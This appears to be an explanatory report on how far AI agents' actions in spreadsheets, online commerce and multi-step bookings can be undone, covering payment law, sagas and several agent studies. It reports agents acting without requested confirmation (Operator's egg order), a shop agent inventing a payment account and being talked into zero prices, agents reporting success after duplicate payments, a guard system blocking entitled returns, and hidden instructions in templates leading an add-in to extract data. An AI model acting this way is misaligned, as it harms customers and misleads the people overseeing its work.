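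Even at the highest of these scores, the agent failed nearly three tasks in ten. Newer models probably fail fewer. In November 2026 Microsoft added GPT-6.2 Sol to the model choices in Excel, along with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 for customers in an early-access programme. Forum questions are also likely to be harder than everyday requests, since people tend to post what they couldn't solve themselves.

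The share of failures that look correct would be more useful than a benchmark score to someone deciding what an agent may do. A benchmark score counts a column of error messages and a plausible but wrong total equally, although the user will see the error messages immediately and may never notice the wrong total. Plausible errors do occur. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, reports that dashboards built by Excel's Agent mode sometimes contain incorrect data, though it considers them a useful starting point.

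A more accurate agent could lead people to check its work less thoroughly. People learn to check every result when an agent makes an error in one workbook out of three. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, they may stop checking, and the remaining errors could go unnoticed for longer.

### When the workbook is no longer a closed file

In the budget example, a person read the wrong total and acted on it. Some workbooks feed data to other software, which can act on a wrong figure before anyone reads it.

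A macro can send an email to every address in a column. Anthropic's add-in doesn't support macros, and OpenAI warns that its add-in may not fully support them, but either agent could change the addresses or amounts that a colleague's macro uses that evening, long after the agent has finished. An agent may also have its own access to email. Anthropic's add-in shares context with its Outlook counterpart, so one conversation can cover both a workbook and an inbox.

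Some formulas contact other computers. Excel's `WEBSERVICE` function fetches data from a web address, and a formula can build that address from the contents of other cells. When Excel calculates the formula, it sends those contents to whoever runs the site, and deleting the formula afterwards doesn't undo that.

This matters most when the agent reads a file from outside the company. Anthropic warns that a vendor's template can contain hidden instructions, and in testing it found cases where these could make the add-in extract sensitive data or change important records. Its older guide lists `WEBSERVICE` and similar functions among those that trigger an approval request. The user should check the destination and the cells involved before approving.

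Other companies' systems may also depend on a cell. Suppose a purchasing team keeps order quantities in a sheet that its ordering software reads every night at midnight. If an agent writes 450 instead of 45, the edit is easy to undo before then. Afterward, the supplier has an order for ten times the intended quantity, and the cost of the mistake depends on the cancellation terms.

Errors spread less visibly through shared dashboards. The owner of a Google Sheet can set it to republish automatically whenever it changes, so readers may see an agent's edit before anyone has reviewed it. Android Authority's *Gemini wants to turn your boring spreadsheets into interactive ones* (2026) describes a newer feature, Canvas, that turns a sheet into an interactive page and keeps the two in sync. People who can only view a Google Sheet can't open its version history, so they might see a wrong figure on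 Monday and a corrected one on Thursday with no sign that the first was a mistake.

### A procedure for agent edits

An operator can deal with most of these problems by letting the agent work on a copy and delaying when anyone else uses the result.

1. **Work on a copy.** Save the workbook in a private folder, and keep the original where the agent can't write to it. A named version in the shared file is a useful extra precaution.

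2. **Cut the live links.** Disable macros, data connections and automatic publishing in the copy, and make sure no ordering or payment system reads from it. Copying a workbook may copy its connections too. If the task needs outside data, paste in a fixed set of values.

3. **Record the control totals.** Before the agent starts, note the main totals, the number of rows and at least one figure from an independent source, such as the accounting system. Also note which of them should change. Grouping costs by supplier, for example, shouldn't alter the grand total at all.

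4. **List the changed formulas.** After the agent finishes, compare the copy with the original instead of relying only on the agent's summary. The `FORMULATEXT` function, available in both Excel and Google Sheets, displays a formula as text so that two versions can be compared. Check the first and last row of every range. In Google Sheets, version history helps by hiding unmodified rows, a default that Google (2025) introduced.

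5. **Recompute the control totals.** Use formulas that the agent didn't write, and find a reason for every difference. A total may match because two errors cancel out, so check some subtotals as well.

6. **Release to readers last.** Pause the original's outgoing links before transferring the approved changes, or the dashboard may publish them at once. Transfer only the changed cells if colleagues have edited the original in the meantime. Check the totals again in the shared workbook, then reconnect the dashboards, and leave any link that sends payments or orders until someone has approved the figures it will use.

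## Finding out what can be taken back in live commerce

Once an order in a spreadsheet has been sent, it is handled by parties the operator doesn't control, such as a supplier, a bank and a carrier. Whether it can still be taken back depends on how far it has got and who has to agree.

### One purchase, from search to return

Suppose a customer in the United States asks an agent to buy a hand-cranked coffee grinder, but the agent buys an electric one for $200 with a credit card.

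| Step | Who can reverse it | Until when | At whose cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nobody needs to | No limit | None |
| Basket | The agent or the customer | Checkout | None |
| Authorisation (the card issuer approves the charge and sets the money aside) | The shop | Capture | Usually none, though the customer's money may stay blocked for days |
| Capture (the shop claims the money) | The shop | It can void the charge until the payment settles, and refund it later | The shop, which may lose its card fees |
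| Dispatch | The shop or the carrier, if either can stop the parcel | Delivery | The shop or the customer, depending on the terms |
| Delivery | The customer, by refusing or returning the parcel | The end of the return period | Often the customer, for postage and any fee |
| Return and refund | Nobody exactly, but the customer can buy again | While the shop has stock | The customer, if the price has risen |

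The agent can undo only the search and the basket by itself. After checkout, it has to ask the shop, which can still cancel the card approval. Visa's dispute guidelines for merchants (2024) call this an authorization reversal. Some shops capture the payment at once and others wait until they ship, and the customer often can't tell which.

The payments industry created these undo windows deliberately. Drawing on a career in payments, Safahi (2026) argues in *Build the Undo First* that people wouldn't have trusted the system without them. Safahi suggests asking how long an ordinary user, upset and in a hurry, would really have to reverse each of an agent's actions.

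The shop's return policy sets the cost. If it charges a $20 restocking fee and postage is $12, the wrong grinder costs $32 to undo. The agent could have looked up both figures beforehand, so the purchase is compensable (class R2). Suppose another shop sells the same grinder for $195 with no returns, and the customer would lose $80 by reselling it. If the agent picks wrongly one time in five, the $200 grinder costs $206.40 on average and the $195 one costs $211. An agent that compares only the listed prices would choose the worse deal. (All these figures are invented.)

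### Disputing a purchase the agent had permission to make

If the shop refuses a return, the customer can complain to the bank that issued the card. *Billing error resolution*, a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives credit card customers 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send a written notice. The bank then has two full billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

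But the grounds for a dispute are narrow. The customer can challenge a charge made by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card, or a charge for goods that differ from what the shop agreed to deliver. Here, the customer had given the agent the card, and the shop delivered the grinder it described.

Visa's own rules allow more time. Quavo's *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a software vendor's copy of one of them, gives the bank 120 days to file a dispute. The count can start from the expected delivery date, which Quavo caps at 540 days after the transaction. This rule helps customers who returned something and never received the refund. According to Visa's *Cancelled Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.7*, the shop can defend itself by showing that the customer agreed to a limited return policy. Online shops collect that agreement with a tick box or a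 button, so an agent that ticks every box at checkout may accept a no-returns policy that the customer never sees.

Claiming fraud probably won't work either. Visa lets a shop respond by showing that at least three details, such as the login, delivery address and email, match an earlier purchase the customer didn't dispute. A purchase an agent makes through the customer's account would usually match all three.

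In an example from TinyFish, an agent allowed to spend up to $500 at travel companies books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the agent stays within the limit and the airline does its job. Visa's April 2026 rules require agent purchases to follow criteria the cardholder has set, but TinyFish points out that the public list of dispute reasons still has no reason that covers a good product the agent shouldn't have chosen.

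It may also be hard to prove what the customer asked for. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer records an order from the customer's account, the AI company records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require a trail linking the companies' systems.

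In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen through Fowler's Instacart account for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking first. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that Operator had failed to do so.

Better records of agent purchases are coming. In July 2026, Visa described live agent purchases at European merchants in which a passkey, a secure form of login, tied each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. Such a record would help a customer whose agent ignored the instruction. It would also make it harder to argue that nobody had authorised the payment.

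KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several large banks, including Bank of America and ING, have warned that customers may have to pay when an authorised agent misunderstands them. American Express, by contrast, promises in *The next generation of commerce* (2026) to cover the full charge, plus reasonable related costs, when a registered agent departs from the purchase the customer approved. The customer has to try returning the item first, and the agent must have sent American Express a confirmed record of the request. A vague request such as "the best grinder" may not qualify, though "a hand-cranked grinder under $100" probably would.

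American Express described this protection as a future service, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) lists it as the only one a card company currently offers. Customers should check that it covers their card and their agent before relying on it.

### How the payment method changes the answer

The customer would be in a weaker position with most other ways of paying.

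| Payment method | Who can reverse a completed payment | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The shop, or the customer's bank after a successful dispute | 60 days from the statement under US law, often 120 days under Visa's rules |
| US bank transfer (ACH) | The sender, through its bank, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days |
| Direct debit in the euro area | The customer, for any reason | Eight weeks |
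| FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service | The recipient, if willing | No guaranteed period |
| Stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency | The recipient, if willing | No guaranteed period |

Reversing a payment doesn't cancel the purchase. A European customer who reclaims a direct debit may still owe the shop for the goods. An ACH reversal corrects an error in the payment itself, so a company can't use one to undo its agent's choice of the wrong supplier.

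Regulation E, a US federal rule, protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers. Its text in the eCFR, the official online version of federal regulations, excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. An official comment in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* makes the consumer fully liable even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. Telling the bank therefore limits future losses but doesn't recover money already spent.

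It isn't settled whether a payment made by a software agent counts as authorised. Under the CFPB's *Definitions*, a person is a human being or an organisation, so a customer could argue that an agent is neither. The bank could reply that the customer gave access to the company running the agent. The law firm FBT Gibbons thinks that if a customer's agent buys the wrong filter at double the price, the payment may count as authorised under current interpretation.

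Instant payments are final by design. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the Federal Reserve recognised this as a problem for consumers, and that people tricked by scammers into authorising a payment can't get a refund under federal law. The sender's bank can ask for the money back by sending a return request, which the Federal Reserve Banks (2024) list among FedNow's messages. According to the law firm McGlinchey, the federal consumer law behind Regulation E overrides FedNow's rules where the two conflict, so consumers keep any protection it gives against unauthorised transfers.

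Stablecoin payments may lack even that protection. FBT Gibbons discusses x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website directly. The payment settles instantly, and neither side has a right to reverse it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so only at the request of a court or the police. An agent that can pay the same shop by credit card or by stablecoin should therefore normally use the card.

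### The law on changing one's mind

In the European Union, the grinder would be easy to return. *Right of withdrawal*, part of an EU directive on consumer rights, gives online customers 14 days to cancel a purchase without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts when they arrive. The seller has to refund the price and standard delivery, while the customer usually pays for return postage and any wear beyond what inspecting the item requires. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to offer a withdrawal function on the website or app where the customer made the purchase.

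Since the customer doesn't need a reason, it makes no difference whether the customer or the agent made the mistake. But the right belongs only to consumers. A company whose agent orders the wrong stock has only the rights in its contract with the supplier.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) also lists exceptions, many of which a shopping agent will come across often. Customers can't withdraw from purchases of food that spoils quickly (which would have included Fowler's eggs), custom-made goods, or hotel rooms and event tickets for particular dates. They also can't withdraw from purchases of goods and services whose price depends on financial-market fluctuations that the seller can't control.

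Some exceptions to the right of withdrawal depend on the customer's consent. Under the version of the directive in Better Regulation's *Exceptions from the right of withdrawal*, a customer who pays for a service loses the right once the seller has fully performed it, if the customer agreed to an early start and acknowledged that the right would be lost. A similar exception covers digital downloads. An agent could give this consent with one click, so a cautious operator would have it stop before ticking a consent box.

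US law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets buyers cancel some sales within three business days, but only sales made at their home or at temporary premises such as a hotel room or fair. Online buyers depend on the shop's policy, except in a few industries with their own rules, such as the 24-hour rule for flights.

US law has a rule about errors in automated transactions. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that, according to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted. It allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Its official comments describe a program as a tool of the person using it, so an agent's order will normally bind the customer.

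The exception is in Minnesota Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2006), which follows the model text. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error "made by the individual" when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. A buyer who types 100 instead of 10 could use it if the order goes through without a confirmation page. The buyer must notify the seller promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them.

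This rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes well, because most shops show the basket before payment, giving a chance to correct it, and a wrong choice by the customer's own software isn't obviously an error by the individual. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* omits the words "by the individual", so a customer there may have a better argument. The rule could become more useful if agents begin to buy through direct connections that have no confirmation step.

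### What a seller can take back

An agent that works for a shop can quickly undo changes to its own settings, but not what customers have already done or learned.

Closo's *Undoing agent actions* shows how much reversibility varies within a single product. Closo makes agents for people who sell on online marketplaces. Its pricing agent can restore an old price within 60 minutes of a change, after which the seller has to enter it by hand. Sellers can reverse changes to titles and descriptions, delete a draft lot (a group of items for sale together), and withdraw a published lot that hasn't sold. Closo can't reverse a sale, recall an offer it has sent to interested buyers, or withdraw a public post promoting an item.

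A shop that removes a listing can publish it again, but on some marketplaces the new listing lacks the old one's watchers, sales history or place in search results. Pausing an advertising campaign stops further spending but doesn't return the money already spent on clicks. If an agent shows a winter coat advertisement to the wrong audience and gets 400 clicks at $1.50 each, the shop has spent $600, most of it wasted, by the time it pauses the campaign.

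When an agent orders too much stock, the cost depends on the supplier's cancellation terms. A mistaken refund is often harder to reverse than a mistaken charge, because the shop usually needs the customer's agreement to take the money again.

Messages may do the most harm relative to the effort of sending them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. In April 2025, an AI support agent at the coding company Cursor told customers about a nonexistent rule limiting each subscription to one device. Cursor apologised and corrected the answer, but some customers had already announced that they were cancelling.

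### A $200 item at $20

Suppose a shop's pricing agent lists the same $200 grinder at $20, and nobody notices for 30 minutes. At two orders a minute, 60 people buy one. If the shop honours the orders, it receives $180 less than intended on each:

60 × ($200 − $20) = $10,800

Restoring the price takes a second, but it doesn't undo any of the 60 orders and may not stop new ones immediately. Closo tells sellers to allow a few minutes for a restored price to reach each marketplace. At this rate, a five-minute delay would bring ten more orders and add $1,800.

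The $10,800 somewhat overstates the loss, because many of those buyers would never have paid $200. If each grinder cost the shop $120, the shop loses $100 on each one, or $6,000 in all, before postage. The other $4,800 is profit the shop might not have made anyway.

Cancelling the orders is much cheaper if the shop can do it before they ship. If it refunds all 60 orders and sends each buyer a $5 voucher, the vouchers cost $300. If 20 grinders have already shipped, the shop is short $3,600 on those and spends $200 on vouchers for the other 40. A marketplace may also impose penalties. Amazon expects sellers to cancel fewer than 2.5% of a week's orders before dispatch. A seller with 1,000 orders that week would reach 6% by cancelling these 60 alone.

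### When the seller may cancel

Whether the shop is allowed to cancel depends largely on when it became bound to sell. Many online shops state in their terms that the customer's order is only an offer, which the shop accepts when it ships the goods. Under such terms, the shop can usually refuse the orders and refund the buyers. If the shop already accepted the order in its confirmation email, it may need to show that the buyer knew the price was a mistake.

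A Singapore shop did so after listing a S$3,854 laser printer for S$66 in 2003. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers between them. The courts found that the buyers knew the price was a mistake and held the contracts void. The $20 grinder would be a harder case, since a buyer might honestly believe that a 90% discount was a clearance price.

When software does the buying, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. In 2017, a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led another firm's trading program to sell Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Because the program followed fixed rules and had no knowledge of its own, the court considered whether its programmer had known of a mistake, and found no such knowledge. A language-model agent might identify a price as absurd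 and buy anyway, and the ruling doesn't settle whether that trade could be reversed.

A seller may also choose not to cancel. In May 2010, a mistake in the pricing software of 6pm.com, a discount site owned by Zappos, capped every price at $49.95 for about six hours. Zappos honoured all the orders and lost more than $1.6 million. The Amazon sellers whose repricing tool cut their prices to 1p in 2014 could not cancel every order, because Amazon had already shipped some of their stock. An AI agent that sets prices can make the same kind of mistake, though neither case involved one.

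### Shops that agents have run

Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over chat. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The agent could raise its prices afterwards, but it couldn't collect more for what it had already sold.

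The Wall Street Journal reported a similar trial in its newsroom in December 2025. Journalists persuaded the agent to cut all its prices to zero, and it ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. In both trials, agents made lasting commitments because someone in a chat asked them to. The results don't show how often a current agent would fail with ordinary customers, because the models are now old and staff enjoyed testing the agent.

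Well-documented losses from ordinary agent purchases are harder to find. The Fortune and Kiplinger articles both use imagined purchases to explain the risk. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people had started buying through agents, which may partly explain the lack of documented losses. Banks and shops also have little incentive to publicize small disputes.

### Four differences from code

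**Other people act on a change immediately.** The 60 buyers bought at the new price before anyone had reviewed it. On a code branch, a wrong number affects nobody until someone merges it, so a reviewer has hours to check it if needed.

**A live store keeps changing while the agent thinks**, unlike files on a private branch, which stay as they were until the agent changes them. If an agent spends three minutes working out why the grinder is selling so fast, six more orders will have come in by the time it finishes. It may also act on old information, such as by ordering stock to match a competitor's sale that has just ended.

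**Undoing a transaction requires other people's cooperation.** A developer can delete a branch without asking anyone, but the customer with the wrong grinder needs help from the shop, the carrier or the bank, and each has its own deadline and money at stake. A shop that wants its shipped grinders back needs the customers to return them.

**Nobody can copy the live market.** A company can duplicate its website and price list, but not its visitors or the competitors who respond. It also can't rerun a past day at a different price. A coding agent can make five attempts from the same starting point and keep the best one, but a pricing agent's second attempt reaches customers who may remember the first.

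### Where the contrast breaks down

Many actions in commerce are as easy to undo as an edit on a code branch. An agent can fill and empty a basket repeatedly, or rewrite an unpublished listing 50 times. Booking a hotel room with free cancellation is nearly as safe if the agent, or a more dependable system, keeps track of the deadline. The booking still affects the hotel, which can't sell the room in the meantime, so an agent that held 40 rooms to keep its options open would cost hotels money.

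Code has irreversible actions too. Publishing a package or pushing a password to a public repository is harder to undo than adding a grinder to a shopping basket. Whether an agent can undo something therefore depends on the action rather than the industry. A company that banned agents from all commerce but let them do anything in code would prohibit some easily reversed actions while allowing others that are much harder to undo.

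The industries still differ in how much of a job an agent can finish before it crosses that line. A coding agent can write and test an entire payment upgrade on a branch, leaving only the merge and release. A buying agent can compare every grinder on the market and fill a basket, but the customer doesn't get a grinder until someone places the order.

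## Undoing a job that has several steps

An order is often one step in a longer job. Say a company asks an agent to set up a small workshop. The agent must book a hotel, buy the speaker a non-refundable $400 flight, and message 12 guests with the date and address. If the flight sells out after the agent has booked the hotel, the company has rooms it doesn't need, which it can cancel for free until 6pm on Friday. If the guests already have the message, some of them will have made plans.

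A single database could make all three changes together or not at all, but a hotel and an airline won't hold rooms and seats while each waits for the other. In *Sagas* (1987), the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement for long jobs. A saga splits the job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn that each finish on their own, and pairs every step with a compensating action, C1, C2, …, Cn. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order:

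C(j−1), …, C2, C1

The order of undoing matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent has also booked a taxi to the hotel, it should cancel the taxi first. If it cancels the hotel first and then crashes, a driver will take the speaker to a hotel where they no longer have a room. The formula also assumes that the failed step left nothing behind.

### Which step goes first

The same three steps carry very different risks depending on their order.

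| Order | What might fail | What is left to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, hotel, message | The hotel is full | A $400 ticket that nobody can use |
| Message, hotel, flight | The flight is sold out | A hotel to cancel and 12 guests with a wrong date |
| Hotel, flight, message | The flight is sold out | A hotel to cancel for free |

Suppose the hotel is full 10% of the time and the flight is sold out 5% of the time (invented figures). Buying the flight first then wastes 0.95 × 0.10 × $400 = $38 per workshop on average. Booking the hotel first wastes nothing if the agent cancels by Friday. Checking for rooms before buying the flight helps, but somebody else may take the last room in between.

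Engineers call the flight the pivot. The agent can back out of the whole job until it books the flight, but after that it can only go forward, so every later step must be one it can safely retry until it works. The message can come after the flight because the agent can resend it if the mail server is down. The agent can't unsend the message, but by then nothing else can fail. A restaurant may be full, so the agent should reserve a cancellable table before booking the flight. Anything else that might be refused, such as a manager's approval of the budget, should also come before the flight.

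Some jobs have two irreversible steps that can both fail. If the workshop also needs a non-refundable $1,000 venue, with a 10% chance that it is taken, and the flight now has only a 2% chance of selling out, the agent can compare the two orders:

- Flight first: 0.98 × 0.10 × $400 = $39.20 wasted on average
- Venue first: 0.90 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $18 wasted on average

The more expensive purchase goes first here because it is more likely to fail. Neither sequence of purchases reduces the figure to zero. For that, the company would need a refundable fare or a seller willing to hold one of the two purchases.

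### Keeping the record outside the model

A saga works only if something records which steps are finished, and language models can lose track of this. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) asked four models to organise a wedding. In the plan, a driver called Pat reached the airport at 12:40. At 1:00 the models were told that an accident had tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, despite having already arrived there. A booking agent that made the same mistake might book a hotel twice or fail to cancel one.

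SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents. In its main example, separate agents book flights, hotels and trains for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and another tracks the $5,000 budget. The system keeps three kinds of record outside the models: the bookings, a log of every operation with its compensating action, and a map of which bookings depend on which. It also stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines. If a train booking fails, the system uses the map to find what it has to cancel, and the agents replan only the affected part. Separate agents, given only a short extract of the job, check for broken constraints.

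The evidence for this design is thin. Chang and Geng compared plans for four scheduling problems case by case and gave no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also call the plan from another model, GPT-o1, feasible. The plans were timetables, so the experiments didn't test whether the cancellations in the travel example would work.

### Why an agent may pay twice

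An outside record matters most after a payment. If the program crashes just after the agent pays for the flight and the harness restores an earlier copy of the agent's memory, the agent may pay again under a new reference number.

A unique request key prevents duplicate purchases if both sides use it properly. Before sending the first request, the harness creates a key for the step, such as "workshop-17-flight", and saves it where a memory restore can't change it. It sends the same key with every attempt. The airline's system carries out the first request with that key and answers any repeat with the original result. *Always-On Agents* similarly recommends that the agent's side record irreversible effects and replay the record after a restore. The agent then reads "paid" and continues to the next step. But *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured each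 tool call takes effect exactly once.

Even without a crash, the agent can't tell whether it has paid if the airline's reply gets lost, because it sees only a timeout. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the list of bookings before retrying can't always prevent a duplicate. If the list is empty after a timeout, the first request may have failed or may still be on its way, and the agent can't tell which. Retrying means paying twice if the first request arrives late, and not retrying leaves the job unfinished if the first request failed. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

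Li tested nine models in simulated services and instructed them to do everything exactly once. When a request's confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the request in only 0.5% of runs if they could check what had happened, but in 56% if the first request was still on its way. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every service supported idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request. In all the remaining cases, the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something, so an operator can't rely on their reports to find double payments.

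Sending a key with a retry prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated office jobs, having them retry after a lost confirmation without checking whether the first attempt had worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, this produced duplicates in 58% of trials. Only three of the 12 jobs used services that recognised keys, so sending keys helped little overall. When the researchers added key support to every service, duplicates fell to zero, and the agents recovered in 97% of the trials where they could do the job when no fault occurred.

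The harness should write the key and tie it to a step in the plan, although this is harder when the agent keeps rewriting its plan. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) tested letting a small model, gpt-oss-20b, supply its own key in 17 replayed failures. This produced no detectable reduction in harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key. The paper also considered deriving the key from the content of the request. On recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. However, in 30 runs it would also have matched changes that the task required, for instance when an agent emptied a basket and properly added the same product again.

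Preventing duplicates also solves only part of the problem. The recorded runs came from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, and the failures were ordinary errors in the agents' own code. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about a quarter of recoveries from half-finished work did lasting harm (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The rest did harm that a request key would not prevent, either deleting a user's data or making a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

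### When the instructions change halfway

Besides undoing a job when a step fails, an agent may have to undo it because the user changes their mind. Zhai and colleagues study this second case and sort actions into four classes. Reversible, compensable and irreversible mean roughly the same as before, but idempotent is narrower than usual and covers only actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as a search. They count a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R4.

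Their claim that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility rests on what a change of plan requires in each class of action. If a new instruction conflicts with a search, the agent loses nothing. If it conflicts with a reversible action, the agent has to undo that action, and if it conflicts with a compensable one, the agent has to at least carry out the compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully meet the new instruction. In the workshop example, moving the event by a week costs nothing before the agent buys the flight and at least $400 afterwards.

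To compare tasks, they define a reversibility ratio:

ρ = number of idempotent and reversible tools ÷ number of all tools available for the task

According to a corollary, a run of n actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. This doesn't follow, because the ratio ρ is based on the number of tools, not on how often the agent uses them. If an agent has ten tools and five of them can book or pay, ρ is 0.5, and the corollary implies an average of at least 50 costly actions in 100. But if the agent searches 95 times and books five times, at most five actions can be costly, and only if they conflict with the new instruction. An operator would learn more from the share of actual tool calls in each class, which the harness can log.

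The second result is a rule for how far to go back. The agent checks its actions in order and finds the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instruction. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything done since, and replans from there. Returning to a later point would leave the conflicting action in place, and returning to an earlier one would discard more good work, so the rule is optimal as long as the agent picks a single point and discards everything after it.

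That condition can be expensive. If the agent booked a hotel and then a restaurant, and the user now wants a different hotel nearby, the rule cancels the restaurant as well, though cancelling only the hotel would be cheaper. The published algorithm also runs its compensating actions in the order the agent first acted, whereas a saga runs them in reverse. Anyone using the algorithm for steps that depend on each other should therefore reverse the loop.

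The experiment, StreamBench, has three jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The main part is 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. In each run the user changed the instructions partway, and a separate instance of the same model scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Score | Steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
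| Known from the start (for comparison) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Restart from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carry on without going back | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule of going back to the first conflict discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than restarting, for a similar score. Much of that ratio comes from the experiment's design. The new instruction always contradicted the first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, so there was seldom more than one step to discard. In a simulation with a scripted stand-in for the model, where the change came after all the risky steps, the rule discarded 2.1 steps and a restart 7.7. The rule also used about 17% more tokens than restarting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the new instruction (2.08).

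The tools were simulated, so no hotel or airline charged a fee. The scores only partly support the claim about flexibility. When every tool was reversible, the rule came within 0.19 points of an agent that knew the instruction from the start. When 75%, 50% and 25% of the tools were reversible, the gap was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points. Revision was therefore harder when some tools were risky, but adding more risky tools didn't make it harder still.

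### Looking for an undo before acting

An agent could also check that a step can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* does this with a handwritten catalogue of which tool reverses which. Before each call that would change something, it searches the catalogue for a sequence of actions that would restore the earlier state. Each action in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets the full confidence value that the catalogue's author assigned to it, compensation gets a reduced score, and an action with no remedy gets 0. The sequence takes the lowest of these scores, and the system refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. A hotel cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of a tenth would score 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and pass. The non-refundable flight would score 0, and the system would refuse it even if the company had asked for that flight.

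*POLAR* tested six models on three kinds of simulated customer service, and its system raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models scored higher on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models mostly scored lower with the system, and the retail score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In retail, the calls the system blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request.

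The gains may not have come from the search for an inverse. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that refused almost every change improved the score by 0.087, and the full version improved it by 0.080. Perhaps a weak agent scores better when something stops it from acting. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm, and the system never runs the inverse it finds, so a passing score shows only that someone wrote down an inverse, not that it works.

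### Trying, undoing and trying again

The clearest evidence that undo helps an agent succeed comes from cloud operations. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repairs faults in running cloud services. One detects the fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair and one undoes failed repairs. The system measures how bad things are as a weighted sum:

severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements + w3 × unhealthy machines

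Before a repair, the system saves the current state. The repair may use up to 20 commands, and no other agent in the group can change anything while it runs. If the severity at the end is no higher than at the start, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent uses a list of the commands to reverse them, starting with the latest. In one example, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The system refuses or replaces commands that can't be undone. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

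With GPT-4o, the system solved nine of 13 test problems. It solved two when allowed only one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo, so that each attempt started from the mess left by the last. Almost all the benefit of retrying therefore depended on returning to a clean state first. The full system took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt.

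The sample was small, at 13 problems in an imitation cloud. On a second set of 18, the system solved half, but in eight problems it succeeded by restarting programs, which made the artificial faults disappear. Chen and colleagues concede that this might not work on real faults. Their guarantee that severity never visibly rises also covers only what the other agents see between repairs, so a customer whose request fails while severity is at 30 will still notice. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that lists this kind of rollback among current practices, finds that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

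### Signs that a planned undo will fail

All of these designs assume that the undo works when the agent needs it. An operator can check for problems in a sandbox before the agent buys the flight.

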